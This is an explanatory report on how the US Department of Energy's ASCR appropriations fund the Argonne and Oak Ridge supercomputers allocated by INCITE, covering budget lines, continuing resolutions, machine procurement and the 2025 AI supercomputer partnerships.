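# How the US Department of Energy funds the Argonne and Oak Ridge supercomputers allocated by INCITE

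## How does federal money reach the computers that INCITE allocates?

INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is a US government program that awards researchers time on supercomputers at two Department of Energy (DOE) national laboratories. Aurora is at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), outside Chicago, and Frontier is at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), in Tennessee. Both are exascale machines, able to perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. The two facilities manage INCITE together. Researchers at universities, government laboratories and companies anywhere in the world can apply.

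An award consists of node-hours. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer (Frontier has 9,856), and a node-hour is the use of one node for an hour. OLCF (2026) announced 75 projects for 2026, including a University of California, San Diego study of a protein on the surface of HIV, which received 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier. The winners get no money from INCITE, and they pay for the time only if they want to keep their results proprietary, in which case the program charges the full cost, according to Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026), in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*.

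The money comes from Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), a program in DOE's Office of Science, which funds basic research and large research facilities. ASCR pays for the staff, electricity and machines at the Argonne and Oak Ridge computing facilities. INCITE allocates a share of the time on those machines and has no line of its own in ASCR's budget tables.

INCITE allocates up to 60% of the available hours, a limit that OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) repeats for the coming year. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) allocates up to another 30%, for work close to DOE's own missions and urgent national needs. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) gives ALCC's share as 10% to 30% on each machine, including one at a third center, in Berkeley. The facilities' directors assign the last 10%.

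Researchers request far more computing time than is available. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which explains ASCR's budget to Congress, reports that demand for 2025 INCITE time was about three times supply and demand for 2025–2026 ALCC time was five times supply. The 2026 INCITE round was somewhat less oversubscribed, with requests at about 2.2 times the available time on Frontier and 1.8 times on Aurora, according to Berrill and colleagues. Reviewers found 88% of the proposals meritorious, and INCITE accepted 46% of the new ones. Because the time is free, high demand brings the facilities no extra income and only gives DOE an argument to use with Congress.

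### From request to law

The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year it ends in. Money for ASCR goes through the same steps each year, though rarely on schedule.

1. **The President's request.** This is a proposal with no legal force. The FY2027 request went to Congress on 3 April 2026, and it sought $1,104.4 million for ASCR.
2. **The House and Senate bills.** Each chamber's appropriations committee writes an Energy and Water Development bill, one of twelve annual spending bills. DOE accounts for roughly 80% of it. The House committee reported its FY2027 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9022* (2026), on 22 May 2026. That bill would give ASCR $1.175 billion, about $70 million more than the President asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), a report by Congress's own research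 agency.
3. **The final bill and its explanatory statement.** Negotiators settle the differences between the chambers. With the bill they publish a statement that breaks the large sums into smaller ones and adds instructions.
4. **Enactment.** Both chambers pass the bill and the President signs it. The amount for the year is then the "enacted level".
5. **Spending.** DOE passes the money to the laboratories, which contractors operate on its behalf.

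These steps can run months past the start of the fiscal year, as they did for FY2026. The House passed its bill in September 2025. The Senate appropriations committee could not reach a bipartisan agreement, so the majority posted a bill on 24 November, almost two months into the fiscal year, without the usual committee session to debate and amend it (Noll, Ross and colleagues, 2025, *Senate Appropriators Release Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill*). The House took up the negotiated version on 8 January 2026, and the President signed it on 23 January.

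In the last step, ASCR's money goes to the laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Funding by Site Detail* assigns $248.8 million of it to Argonne and $281.9 million to Oak Ridge for FY2026. The budgets of the two computing facilities are nearly as large, so most of the ASCR money at these laboratories is for supercomputing.

### Which amounts bind the department

The figures in a DOE budget table do not all have the same legal weight. The appropriations act itself sets one amount for the whole Science account, which was $8.4 billion in FY2026. (Some DOE tables show $8.25 billion. The gap equals the $150 million that the act draws from unspent infrastructure money, and ASCR's figure is the same on either count.)

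ASCR's own amount comes from the explanatory statement. Such a statement is ordinarily guidance, but Congress can give it the force of law by referring to it in the act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026) explains. The FY2026 act does this for the statement's funding table. Section 301(d), as printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), requires DOE to spend its money in the amounts in the table's "Final Bill" column. To raise or lower a program's funding by more than $5 million or 10%, whichever is less, DOE must ask both appropriations committees at least 30 days ahead and get their approval. The $5 million limit applies to ASCR because it is less than half of one percent of ASCR's budget.

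The law is much looser below that level. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists the amounts that Congress controls, including a single line of $1,116.3 million for ASCR. Argonne and Oak Ridge have no lines of their own in that list, and their separate budgets are in DOE's more detailed tables. On a plain reading of section 301, DOE could move $10 million from one facility to the other without asking, since the ASCR total would stay the same. Congress can restrict such transfers by naming an amount for a facility in the prose of the statement. Section 4 of the act gives the statement the same standing as the report of a House–Senate conference. DOE has good reason to respect such a report because the same committees write its next budget.

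### When Congress is late

If a fiscal year begins without a new appropriation, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies, usually at the previous year's level. If it passes neither, agencies face a funding gap and may have to shut down.

ASCR is now funded by such a stopgap. The House voted on 1 September for a resolution lasting until 11 December (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026). With that date days away, another extension is the most likely outcome. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the appropriations committee, as expecting one that lasts "until sometime in February or March".

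The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the standard clauses, which extend the previous year's funding and bar new activities. ASCR therefore spends at its FY2026 rate. For ASCR as a whole, that is slightly more than the President requested for FY2027, but about $5 million a month less than the House bill would provide. A stopgap hurts a facility that had planned for growth, and all the facilities have to absorb any increases in power bills and salaries. It would also normally keep DOE from starting new work, such as the early work on a quantum computing user facility included in the FY2027 request.

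INCITE awards computer time by calendar year, so the last three months of the 2026 awards fall in FY2027 and run on stopgap money. INCITE's schedule also called for notifying the 2027 winners in November 2026 and starting their awards on 1 February 2027, so the program commits machine time before anyone knows the budget that will pay for it.

A full-year stopgap also gives DOE more freedom to decide how to spend the money within each account. In FY2025 Congress held most accounts at their FY2024 level and wrote no new table detailing the spending within them. DOE then drew up its own spending plan. According to the Congressional Research Service, that plan cut funding for wind, solar and hydrogen research from $625 million in FY2024 to $108 million. DOE had the same freedom over funding for the supercomputers but made no comparable cut.

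### The FY2026 budget, line by line

The table works ASCR's FY2026 enacted budget down to the two facilities.

| Budget line | FY2026 enacted ($ million) | Share of ASCR |
|---|---:|---:|
| **ASCR, total** | **1,116.3** | **100%** |
| Research in mathematics, computer science and new computing technologies | 332.6 | 30% |
| **Computing and network facilities** | **783.7** | **70%** |
| – Leadership Computing Facilities | 513.0 | 46% |
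| – – Argonne (ALCF) | 238.0 | 21% |
| – – Oak Ridge (OLCF) | 275.0 | 25% |
| – Production computing (Berkeley center and a planned data facility) | 170.3 | 15% |
| – Research network | 97.3 | 9% |
| – Software and services linking the facilities | 3.1 | under 1% |

The two facilities receive about 46% of ASCR's funding, 1.5 times as much as all of its research. That is only around 6% of the Office of Science's total funding.

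According to DOE's congressional justification, the $513.0 million pays for staff, electricity, floor space, maintenance, payments on leased systems and help for users. That help is important because programs written for ordinary clusters need a good deal of rewriting to run well across thousands of nodes. The line also covers test machines with unusual AI chips, access to commercial quantum computers, and the upkeep of software from DOE's earlier exascale project.

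Each facility's budget also covers preparation for its next machine. ASCR has no separate construction line for big projects, unlike other parts of the Office of Science. High Energy Physics, for example, had $260 million in FY2026 for a neutrino experiment. The project to replace Frontier, OLCF-6, is funded from the same $275 million that keeps Frontier running, and Argonne's upgrade project, ALCF-4, is funded from the $238 million for Argonne's facility. A facility's budget can therefore rise because a new system is on its way, without giving users more computing time that year. Leasing or buying the machines involves its own contracts and approvals.

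For FY2026, DOE planned for 1,800 users at Argonne and 1,900 at Oak Ridge. Its latest figures for FY2025 are 2,103 and 1,738, respectively. These counts include all users of the facilities, however they got their time.

### What an hour costs

DOE plans for 7,008 operating hours a year at each facility, which is 80% of the hours in a year. Dividing the FY2026 budgets by that number gives a rough cost for each hour of operation:

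- Argonne: $238 million ÷ 7,008 hours ≈ $34,000 an hour
- Oak Ridge: $275 million ÷ 7,008 hours ≈ $39,000 an hour

These are the costs of keeping a whole facility open, and an INCITE project uses only part of a machine. Frontier's 9,856 nodes, running for 7,008 hours, would supply about 69 million node-hours at roughly $4 each. At that rate, the median Frontier award for 2026, 700,000 node-hours, would be worth about $2.8 million. This is consistent with Berrill and colleagues' advice to applicants that an average award is "equivalent to several million dollars".

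No one pays $2.8 million for the award, though, and canceling it would save DOE very little, since the staff and the machine would still be there and another project would use the time. The $4 rate is also an inexact measure of what Frontier costs. It includes Oak Ridge's spending on Frontier's successor, the quantum program and other things that Frontier's users never use, which makes it too high, but it leaves out money spent in earlier years to build Frontier, which makes it too low. The rate also depends on a planning figure of 7,008 hours, and if the machine runs for longer than that, each hour costs less.

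## How have appropriations for the two facilities changed?

ASCR's annual funding grew from roughly $230 million in FY2005, when the leadership facilities were starting up, to $1,116.3 million in FY2026. Most of that growth came before FY2021. The total has risen slowly since, while the share going to Argonne and Oak Ridge has continued to increase.

| Fiscal year | ASCR ($ million) | Argonne (ALCF) | Oak Ridge (OLCF) | Both facilities | Source |
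|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2005 enacted | about 230 | – | – | – | uncited |
| 2010 enacted | about 394 | – | – | – | uncited |
| 2016 enacted | about 621 | about 77 | about 104 | about 181 | uncited |
| 2020 enacted | about 980 | about 150 | about 225 | about 375 | uncited |
| 2023 enacted | about 1,068 | – | – | – | uncited |
| 2024 enacted | about 1,016 | – | – | – | uncited |
| 2025 enacted | 1,036.2 | – | – | 475.2 | Department of Energy |
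| 2026 enacted | 1,116.3 | 238.0 | 275.0 | 513.0 | Department of Energy |
| *2027 request* | *1,104.4* | – | – | *490.0* | Department of Energy |

The figures for FY2025 onward are exact. Earlier figures are approximate and not sourced here. They show the trend but should be checked against each year's budget justification before use. This also applies to all pre-FY2025 ASCR figures below, including past requests. A dash means no figure is given.

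The table also leaves out money provided outside the annual bills. The largest such sum was $164 million for ASCR's facilities in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, available through FY2027 according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about a sixth of a normal year's ASCR budget, so funding in the early 2020s was somewhat higher than the table shows.

### From the founding to exascale

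DOE chose Oak Ridge to build a leadership-class computer in 2004, and Congress authorized such facilities in a law passed late that year. Argonne's facility followed in 2006. DOE wanted the two centers to have different kinds of machines, and it still does. Its FY2027 budget justification describes the "architecturally distinct" systems as a way to manage risk. If one laboratory's design performs poorly, the other need not be affected.

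The two facilities' combined budget rose most steeply during the preparations for exascale, roughly doubling from about $181 million in FY2016 to $375 million in FY2020. DOE dates the deployment of the two exascale machines to 2021 (Frontier) and 2023 (Aurora), so funding rose well before either machine provided computing time.

Argonne's budget has grown by almost 60% since FY2020, compared with a little over 20% for Oak Ridge's. Aurora's later arrival probably explains some of the difference.

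### The Exascale Computing Project

The exascale effort also included a separate Exascale Computing Project (ECP), which paid for scientific applications, system software and hardware research with computer makers. The Office of Science ran it jointly with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. The facilities bought Frontier and Aurora out of their own budgets, so ECP spending is not part of the price of either computer.

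ECP had its own line in ASCR's budget starting in FY2017. The line peaked at about $233 million in FY2019 and then shrank as the work finished. It fell to about $189 million in FY2020, $77 million in FY2023 and $14 million in FY2024, and no longer appears in DOE's figures for FY2025.

From FY2019 to FY2025, ASCR's total rose by about $100 million even though the ECP line fell by about $233 million, so the rest of ASCR grew by about $333 million. The total fell only in FY2024, by about $52 million. ECP's line fell by about $63 million that year, so the rest of the program still grew slightly.

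Congress let ASCR keep the money, and much of it went to the leadership facilities, whose share of ASCR's funding rose from about 38% in FY2020 to 46% in FY2025. Some of ECP's work also continues under other budget headings. The Department of Energy pays to make critical ECP software reliable enough for routine use, partly through a research line called Advanced Computing Technologies.

### The FY2025 stopgap and the FY2026 increase

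The full-year continuing resolution for FY2025 kept the Science account at its FY2024 level of $8,240 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. ASCR's funding within that account rose by about $20 million, to $1,036.2 million. Although this amount is listed as "enacted," it is in effect DOE's division of a fixed sum, because the department drew up its own spending plan that year.

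Congress returned to a regular bill for FY2026 and gave ASCR $80.1 million more, an increase of 7.7%. DOE's table shows where it went:

| Part of ASCR | FY2025 enacted ($ million) | FY2026 enacted | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leadership Computing Facilities | 475.2 | 513.0 | +37.8 |
| Research | 310.0 | 332.6 | +22.6 |
| Production computing | 154.5 | 170.3 | +15.8 |
| Research network | 93.5 | 97.3 | +3.7 |
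| Software and services linking the facilities | 3.0 | 3.1 | +0.1 |

The two leadership facilities received nearly half of the new money, about in line with their existing share. Their 8.0% increase was only slightly larger than ASCR's overall increase.

### After inflation

A dollar bought much more in 2005 than it does now. The index used here is the Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U), which averaged about 195.3 in 2005 and 313.7 in 2024. Converting the FY2005 budget into 2024 dollars gives:

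- $230 million × (313.7 ÷ 195.3) ≈ $369 million
- $1,016 million (FY2024) ÷ $369 million ≈ 2.75

ASCR's budget therefore grew by a factor of about 2.75 in real terms over those 19 years, compared with about 4.4 in nominal dollars. The calculation treats fiscal and calendar years as the same, which makes little difference over a period this long. The choice of index matters more, because CPI-U tracks the prices of household purchases, while a computing center spends its money on processors, electricity and specialized staff. The Congressional Research Service adjusts DOE's totals with price indexes published with the President's budget, which would give a somewhat different ratio.

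ASCR's FY2026 budget is about 4.5% above its FY2023 budget, but consumer prices rose by more than 5% between 2023 and 2025 alone. The record FY2026 appropriation is therefore probably a little smaller in real terms than the FY2023 one.

### Does Congress give ASCR more than the President asks for?

Sometimes. It depends mostly on what the President has asked for.

| Fiscal year | Request ($ million) | Enacted ($ million) | Difference |
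|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | about 722 | about 810 | +88 |
| 2019 | about 899 | about 936 | +37 |
| 2020 | about 921 | about 980 | +59 |
| 2021 | about 988 | about 1,015 | +27 |
| 2022 | about 1,040 | about 1,035 | −5 |
| 2023 | about 1,069 | about 1,068 | −1 |
| 2024 | about 1,126 | about 1,016 | −110 |
| 2025 | about 1,153 | 1,036.2 | −117 |

Over these eight years, Congress gave ASCR more than the first Trump administration requested in each of the first four and less than the Biden administration requested in each of the last four, though the FY2022 and FY2023 amounts were almost the same as the requests. The Trump administration had sought deep cuts to much of DOE's research. The Biden administration's last two requests were for large increases, at a time when Congress was holding down spending generally, and ASCR got none of the requested growth.

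So a request is a poor forecast of ASCR's budget, and the previous year's appropriation is a better one. From FY2021 to FY2025, the enacted annual amount stayed between about $1,015 million and $1,068 million, while the requests rose by $165 million.

The FY2027 request returns to the earlier pattern. It would cut the Office of Science by 13%, but ASCR by only 1.1%. Biological and Environmental Research, another Office of Science program, would lose 54%, according to the Congressional Research Service.

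Funding for ASCR's leadership facilities would fall by $23.0 million, or 4.5%, almost twice the program's net loss of $11.9 million. Research funding would also fall, by $10.0 million, while funding for production computing and the research network would grow. The Department of Energy calls the reductions at the computing centers "modest" and plans to keep Frontier and Aurora in full operation, but it does not itemize what the facilities would cut.

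### Why the FY2026 science total is both $8.25 billion and $8.4 billion

Only the higher total includes the $150 million in unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law. Congress made similar transfers across DOE's energy programs, which include the Science account. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill* puts the programs' FY2026 funding at $16.6 billion, with $15.1 billion in new money and $1.5 billion in transfers.

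Official summaries don't always distinguish new money from repurposed money. The House Appropriations Committee accurately describes the $8.4 billion as "total resources". The Senate Appropriations Committee calls the same sum "new directed funding", although part of it was repurposed from earlier appropriations.

The House bill for FY2027 would provide $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, but the size of the increase depends on the starting total. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* starts from $8.25 billion and reports an increase of $275 million, while the House Appropriations Committee starts from $8.4 billion and reports an increase of $125 million.

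DOE's overview of its FY2027 science request implies a third total for FY2026, $8,240 million, because it gives the request as $7,138.8 million and the decrease from FY2026 as $1,101.2 million. This total is the FY2025 amount, so the overview seems to have used the wrong year as its baseline.

### Where the FY2027 budget stands on 6 December 2026

Congress has not settled ASCR's budget for the fiscal year that began on 1 October.

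The House committee's bill would give ASCR $1.175 billion, the most of any known proposal and $59 million (about 5%) more than in FY2026. The total doesn't determine how much Argonne and Oak Ridge would receive, but if they kept their present 46% share, they would get about $540 million between them, $50 million more than in the request.

The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 25 on 20 May, according to the American Public Power Association. (The Congressional Research Service dates the approval to 22 April, but the May date fits better with the bill's formal report to the House on 22 May.)

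It is unclear whether the full House has voted on the energy and water bill. *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills* (Picon, 2026) reported on 22 June that members had introduced amendments ahead of a debate. Two days later, the House Rules Committee issued *H. Rept. 119-707* (2026), which covered the bill together with the State Department's spending bill and two others. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 State Department spending bill passed by House* (2026) reported on 15 July that the House had passed the State Department bill. That is not evidence that the House voted on the energy and water bill, so the $1.175 billion is best treated as a committee figure.

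The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its energy and water text much later, on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, along with an explanatory statement and a summary. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, described the release as the end of a long delay for the science agencies. The Senate committee's amount for ASCR is unconfirmed, and it may not match the House figure or fall midway between that figure and the request.

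ASCR is funded by the continuing resolution that expires on 11 December. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the funding levels and the proposed limits on how agencies may use the money are both still under negotiation. At the FY2026 rate, the leadership facilities' line comes to about $42.8 million a month, or roughly $101 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. The requested budget would have provided about $97 million over the same period.

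A cut is harder to absorb the later in the fiscal year Congress enacts it. If stopgap funding continues until the end of February and Congress then adopts the President's proposed $490 million for the two facilities, they would already have used about $214 million at the FY2026 rate. The remaining $276 million would give them about $39.5 million a month for seven months. That is nearly 8% less than the FY2026 rate, although the cut for the full year would be 4.5%.

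## What do the machines cost, and how are they bought?

In 2019, DOE valued the Aurora contract at more than $500 million and the Frontier contract at more than $600 million. Neither sum appears as a line in ASCR's budget. The laboratories pay for the machines over many years from the same funding that covers their staff and electricity.

### How a purchase works

DOE runs the purchase of a large supercomputer as a project with numbered approval points, called Critical Decisions (CDs). With DOE's approval, the company or university group that operates the laboratory signs the contract with the vendor.

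1. **Mission need (CD-0).** The laboratory makes the case that its current machine will fall short of what researchers need. It doesn't propose a particular computer yet.
2. **Choice of approach (CD-1).** DOE compares the alternatives, such as keeping the old machine for longer, and approves a cost range.
3. **Request for proposals.** The laboratory publishes its requirements and vendors bid. Laboratories often do this jointly. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, ran a joint purchase called CORAL that led to Frontier's predecessor, Summit, and the first Aurora contract. A second round in 2018 led to Frontier.
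4. **Contracts.** The build contract sets a fixed price for a machine that meets stated performance targets. The vendor often signs before it has finished designing the chips. Separate payments cover "non-recurring engineering", the one-time work of adapting the vendor's products to the laboratory's needs.
5. **Baseline (CD-2) and go-ahead (CD-3).** CD-2 fixes the project's cost, scope and schedule, and CD-3 lets the main spending begin. DOE sometimes combines the two.
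6. **Delivery and acceptance.** Laboratory staff check that the machine works, reaches its promised speed and stays stable under a realistic workload. Most of the vendor's money depends on passing these tests.
7. **Completion (CD-4) and payment.** In a typical lease, a finance company pays the vendor after acceptance, and the laboratory repays it with interest over several years.

The contract can come before CD-2, since it is hard to fix a project's cost without a vendor's price.

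DOE also pays for some vendor engineering before it chooses a machine. In 2017 the Exascale Computing Project awarded six companies $258 million over three years for hardware research, and the companies had to cover at least 40% of the total cost. The six included AMD, Cray and Intel, which later supplied the exascale machines.

### Where the payments appear in the budget

ASCR's budget for capital equipment is $5 million a year, and Frontier cost about 120 times that. The Department of Energy lists no "major items of equipment", its term for purchases above $10 million, in FY2025, FY2026 or the FY2027 request, even though it expects the delivery phase for Frontier's successor to begin in FY2027.

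DOE's budget line for the Leadership Computing Facilities covers lease payments, but DOE doesn't say how much they come to. The separate entry for Oak Ridge mentions maintenance but not leases, so the budget doesn't show whether Oak Ridge still owes payments on Frontier.

Leasing spares Congress a sudden jump in spending when a machine arrives, but it commits part of later budgets. A laboratory can't easily skip a lease payment if its budget is cut, so the cut would fall harder on its other spending.

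### Announced prices

| Machine | Announced | Value | What the value covers | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Titan (Oak Ridge) | October 2011 | over $97 million | Upgrade of an existing machine, Jaguar, with services | uncited |
| Summit (Oak Ridge) | November 2014 | $325 million for two machines | Summit and Livermore's Sierra; no separate price announced | uncited |
| Aurora, first design (Argonne) | April 2015 | $200 million | Aurora and a smaller machine, Theta | uncited |
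| Aurora, exascale design (Argonne) | March 2019 | over $500 million | The system, from Intel with Cray as subcontractor | uncited |
| Frontier (Oak Ridge) | May 2019 | over $600 million | The system and vendor engineering, the latter about $100 million | uncited |
| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | October 2025 | no separate price published | "More than $1 billion" covers Discovery and a second machine, Lux | Department of Energy |

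The uncited values should be checked against the original announcements before use, as should the dates and sums in the histories of Aurora and Frontier below. The price of a machine normally excludes work on buildings, power and cooling.

Bloomberg Government's *AMD and US Department of Energy Enter $1B AI Partnership* (2025) and insideHPC's *HPE to Build AMD-Powered Exascale and AI Supercomputers for Oak Ridge* (2025) both give $1 billion for Discovery and a second machine together. The Department of Energy's own figure, in *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), is for "public-private investment", so it includes company money. The price of Discovery alone can't be worked out from it.

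Computing power has become much cheaper even as the machines have become more expensive. Titan cost about $5.5 million per petaflop (a million billion calculations a second) on the standard speed test, and Frontier cost about $0.5 million per petaflop when it first ran the test. The real drop in cost was probably larger, because Titan reused Jaguar's cabinets.

### Aurora's delays and new price

Intel won the first Aurora contract in 2015. It was to deliver a 180-petaflop machine in 2018, using a future chip called Knights Hill.

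Intel dropped that chip in 2017. DOE decided to skip the 180-petaflop machine and have Intel build an exascale one for 2021. DOE and Intel announced the new price of more than $500 million in March 2019. This price appears to have replaced the $200 million in the earlier contract, so the two sums shouldn't be added.

The new design depended on another unfinished Intel chip, a graphics processor called Ponte Vecchio. In July 2020 Intel disclosed that its next manufacturing process was behind schedule, and Aurora was delayed again. Workers finished installing the machine's 10,624 nodes in June 2023. Aurora passed one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) on the standard test in May 2024, and Argonne opened it to researchers in January 2025, about seven years after the original target.

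DOE agreed to pay at least 2.5 times the original price for a machine with about eleven times the planned peak speed. The price per peak petaflop fell from roughly $1.1 million to $0.25 million. Most of the increase therefore paid for a faster machine, so calling it all a cost overrun would be misleading.

Intel seems to have borne much of the cost of the later delay. In October 2021 it told investors to expect a $300 million charge from its federal business, which press reports linked to Aurora. If all of it came from Aurora, the charge equaled up to 60% of the announced contract value. The charge could reflect a penalty, a lower price or costs that Intel couldn't recover, so it wasn't necessarily a payment to DOE, and DOE's final bill may differ from the $500 million announced.

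A fixed price protected DOE from some of Intel's extra costs, but researchers still lost computing time because Aurora was late. Argonne retired its previous flagship, Mira, at the end of 2019 and had to rely on Theta, which was far smaller than Aurora. In 2021 the laboratory bought Polaris, a 44-petaflop machine, partly to help researchers prepare for Aurora.

### Frontier's cost per year

Frontier went much more smoothly under a similar contract. Cray, which HPE bought later that year, signed in May 2019 for delivery in 2021, and the hardware arrived on schedule. In May 2022, Frontier became the first machine to pass one exaflop on the standard test. It didn't fully open to users until April 2023, but the announced price didn't change.

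One difference was that AMD had Frontier's chips made by an outside company whose manufacturing process already worked, while Aurora depended on Intel for both chip design and much of the manufacturing. DOE's policy of buying different designs for the two laboratories let INCITE award exascale time on Frontier while Aurora was still unfinished.

Spreading Frontier's contract price over its working life gives a rough yearly cost. Assuming six years of service, from 2023 until Discovery takes over in about 2029:

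- $600 million ÷ 6 years = $100 million a year
- $100 million ÷ $275 million ≈ 36% of Oak Ridge's FY2026 facility budget

Spread over five years of service, the cost would be $120 million a year, or 44% of that budget. Over eight years, it would be $75 million a year, or 27%.

The $100 million should not be added to the $275 million, because any lease payments Oak Ridge still makes on Frontier are already in its budget, and earlier budgets paid for the vendor engineering. The comparison only shows how large the machine's price is relative to the cost of running the facility. Spread over Frontier's roughly 69 million node-hours a year, the $100 million is about $1.45 per node-hour.

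### The October 2025 partnerships

In October 2025, DOE announced three AI supercomputers under a new arrangement in which DOE and its partner companies all invest and share the computing power. AMD is the main partner for Lux, at Oak Ridge, and Nvidia and Oracle are the partners for Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne.

| | Lux | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 4,032 from AMD | 10,000 from Nvidia | 100,000 from Nvidia |
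| Source of capital | DOE and companies; split not announced | DOE and companies; split not announced | DOE and companies; split not announced |
| Legal owner | Not named in the announcement | Not named in the announcement | Not named in the announcement |
| Users | Half Genesis Mission, half paying users | DOE researchers; industry share not announced | DOE researchers; industry share not announced |
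| Status, 6 December 2026 | Operating | Due in 2026; start of service unconfirmed | No delivery date in the announcement |
| INCITE share | None in the published terms | None announced | None announced |

The terms are clearest for Lux, which OLCF operates for DOE, as it did earlier machines. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led program that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The other half is for paid use at DOE's rate for user facilities, and customers can keep their results private. AMD will use some of that half for development and testing and offer some to partners it chooses. It isn't clear whether AMD pays cash for its own hours or receives them in return for its investment.

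These two halves take up all of Lux's time, so researchers can't use it through INCITE. They would need a Genesis Mission project or the money to pay for time. One likely commercial user is Arena Physica, which plans to train a model of electromagnetic fields on Lux with AMD. According to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026), the company hasn't disclosed its access arrangement or the cost.

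Lux is running, though it started late. DOE had promised it for early 2026, but by July the expected start for funded projects was October, according to StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026). *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reported that Lux entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place on 16 November. It scored 221 petaflops, about a sixth of Frontier's score. The ranking understates Lux's value for AI because the test uses high-precision arithmetic, while AI training can use much less precise numbers. OLCF puts Lux's training speed at 20 exaflops at the lower precision.

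The schedule for the Argonne machines is less certain. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) promised immediate access to Oracle's computers, then Equinox in 2026 and Solstice at an unstated date. *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) gave the first half of 2026 for Equinox. But *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described Lux on 20 November as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, which suggests that Equinox had not yet entered full service.

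Equinox may also be closer to an ordinary purchase than Solstice. Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer* mentions "industry investments and use cases" only for Solstice, although DOE uses the phrase "shared investments" for the whole partnership.

DOE still has to pay to house and run the machines. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reported that DOE's FY2027 request includes $1.2 billion for these costs and for quantum computing work. The money would go to the Office of AI and Quantum, a new DOE office separate from the Office of Science. ASCR's computing facilities are helping that office deploy and manage the machines, so staff paid from the ASCR budget may do some of the work.

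### Is the new arrangement a good deal?

The main argument for sharing the investment is speed. DOE says it can cut the time to set up a supercomputer from years to months. Lux took about thirteen months from its announcement to its Top500 debut, while Discovery will take at least two years from its announcement to delivery.

The financing probably explains only part of the speed. Lux uses chips that AMD was already selling, while Discovery needs chips that AMD had not yet released when DOE announced the machine. DOE can also get smaller systems quickly by older routes. Argonne announced three more AI systems alongside Equinox and Solstice. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* attributes these three to an "existing partnership" with Nvidia, HPE and the technology supplier World Wide Technology.

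Private capital can also let DOE get a machine without paying its full price, while the companies get a large site for testing and showing off their products. How good a deal this is depends on how much each side put in. The published terms aren't enough to tell whether half of Lux's time is a bargain for AMD or a fair return.

The arrangement also raises a question about competition. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright described Discovery as part of "a competitive procurement process" and Lux as "a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships". DOE may have considered other partners for Lux, but an open request for proposals gives the public better evidence that no other vendor would have offered more.

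Access is also a concern. INCITE chooses projects by scientific review and gives them free computing time, whereas AMD can choose its Lux partners for commercial reasons. AMD also has an interest in what those partners report about its chips. Paying customers should at least help cover the running costs.

Those costs could be very large for Solstice. An Nvidia Blackwell chip uses roughly 1 kilowatt at full load, so 100,000 of them would need about 100 megawatts. Running them all year at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $53 million, more than a fifth of the Argonne facility's FY2026 budget. This excludes power for cooling and the rest of the machine's electronics. The chips would run below full load some of the time, and DOE might not pay the whole bill, but even a donated or shared machine of this size would be expensive to run.

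### The next INCITE machines

OLCF-6, the project to replace Frontier with Discovery, has passed CD-2, and the Department of Energy (DOE) expects it to enter the delivery phase in FY2027. Oak Ridge is due to receive the machine in 2028. HPE (2025) says Discovery will raise productivity by up to ten times. DOE hasn't said how it will divide time on Discovery, but because the machine is Frontier's successor, its time would normally go to INCITE and the facility's other allocation programs.

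Argonne's upgrade project, ALCF-4, seems to be at an earlier stage. In its FY2027 justification, DOE says it is "implementing" the project but gives no vendor, price or delivery date. DOE mentions CD-2 for OLCF-6 and for the next machine at Berkeley but not for ALCF-4, which suggests that ALCF-4 hasn't reached CD-2.

The FY2027 request would cut the two facilities' combined budget by $23 million while increasing support for the upgrade projects, so the facilities' other spending would have to fall by more than $23 million. Budgets could tighten further once Oak Ridge accepts Discovery, if lease payments on it begin while the laboratory is still running Frontier.

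## What has Congress argued about in funding AI at DOE's computing facilities?

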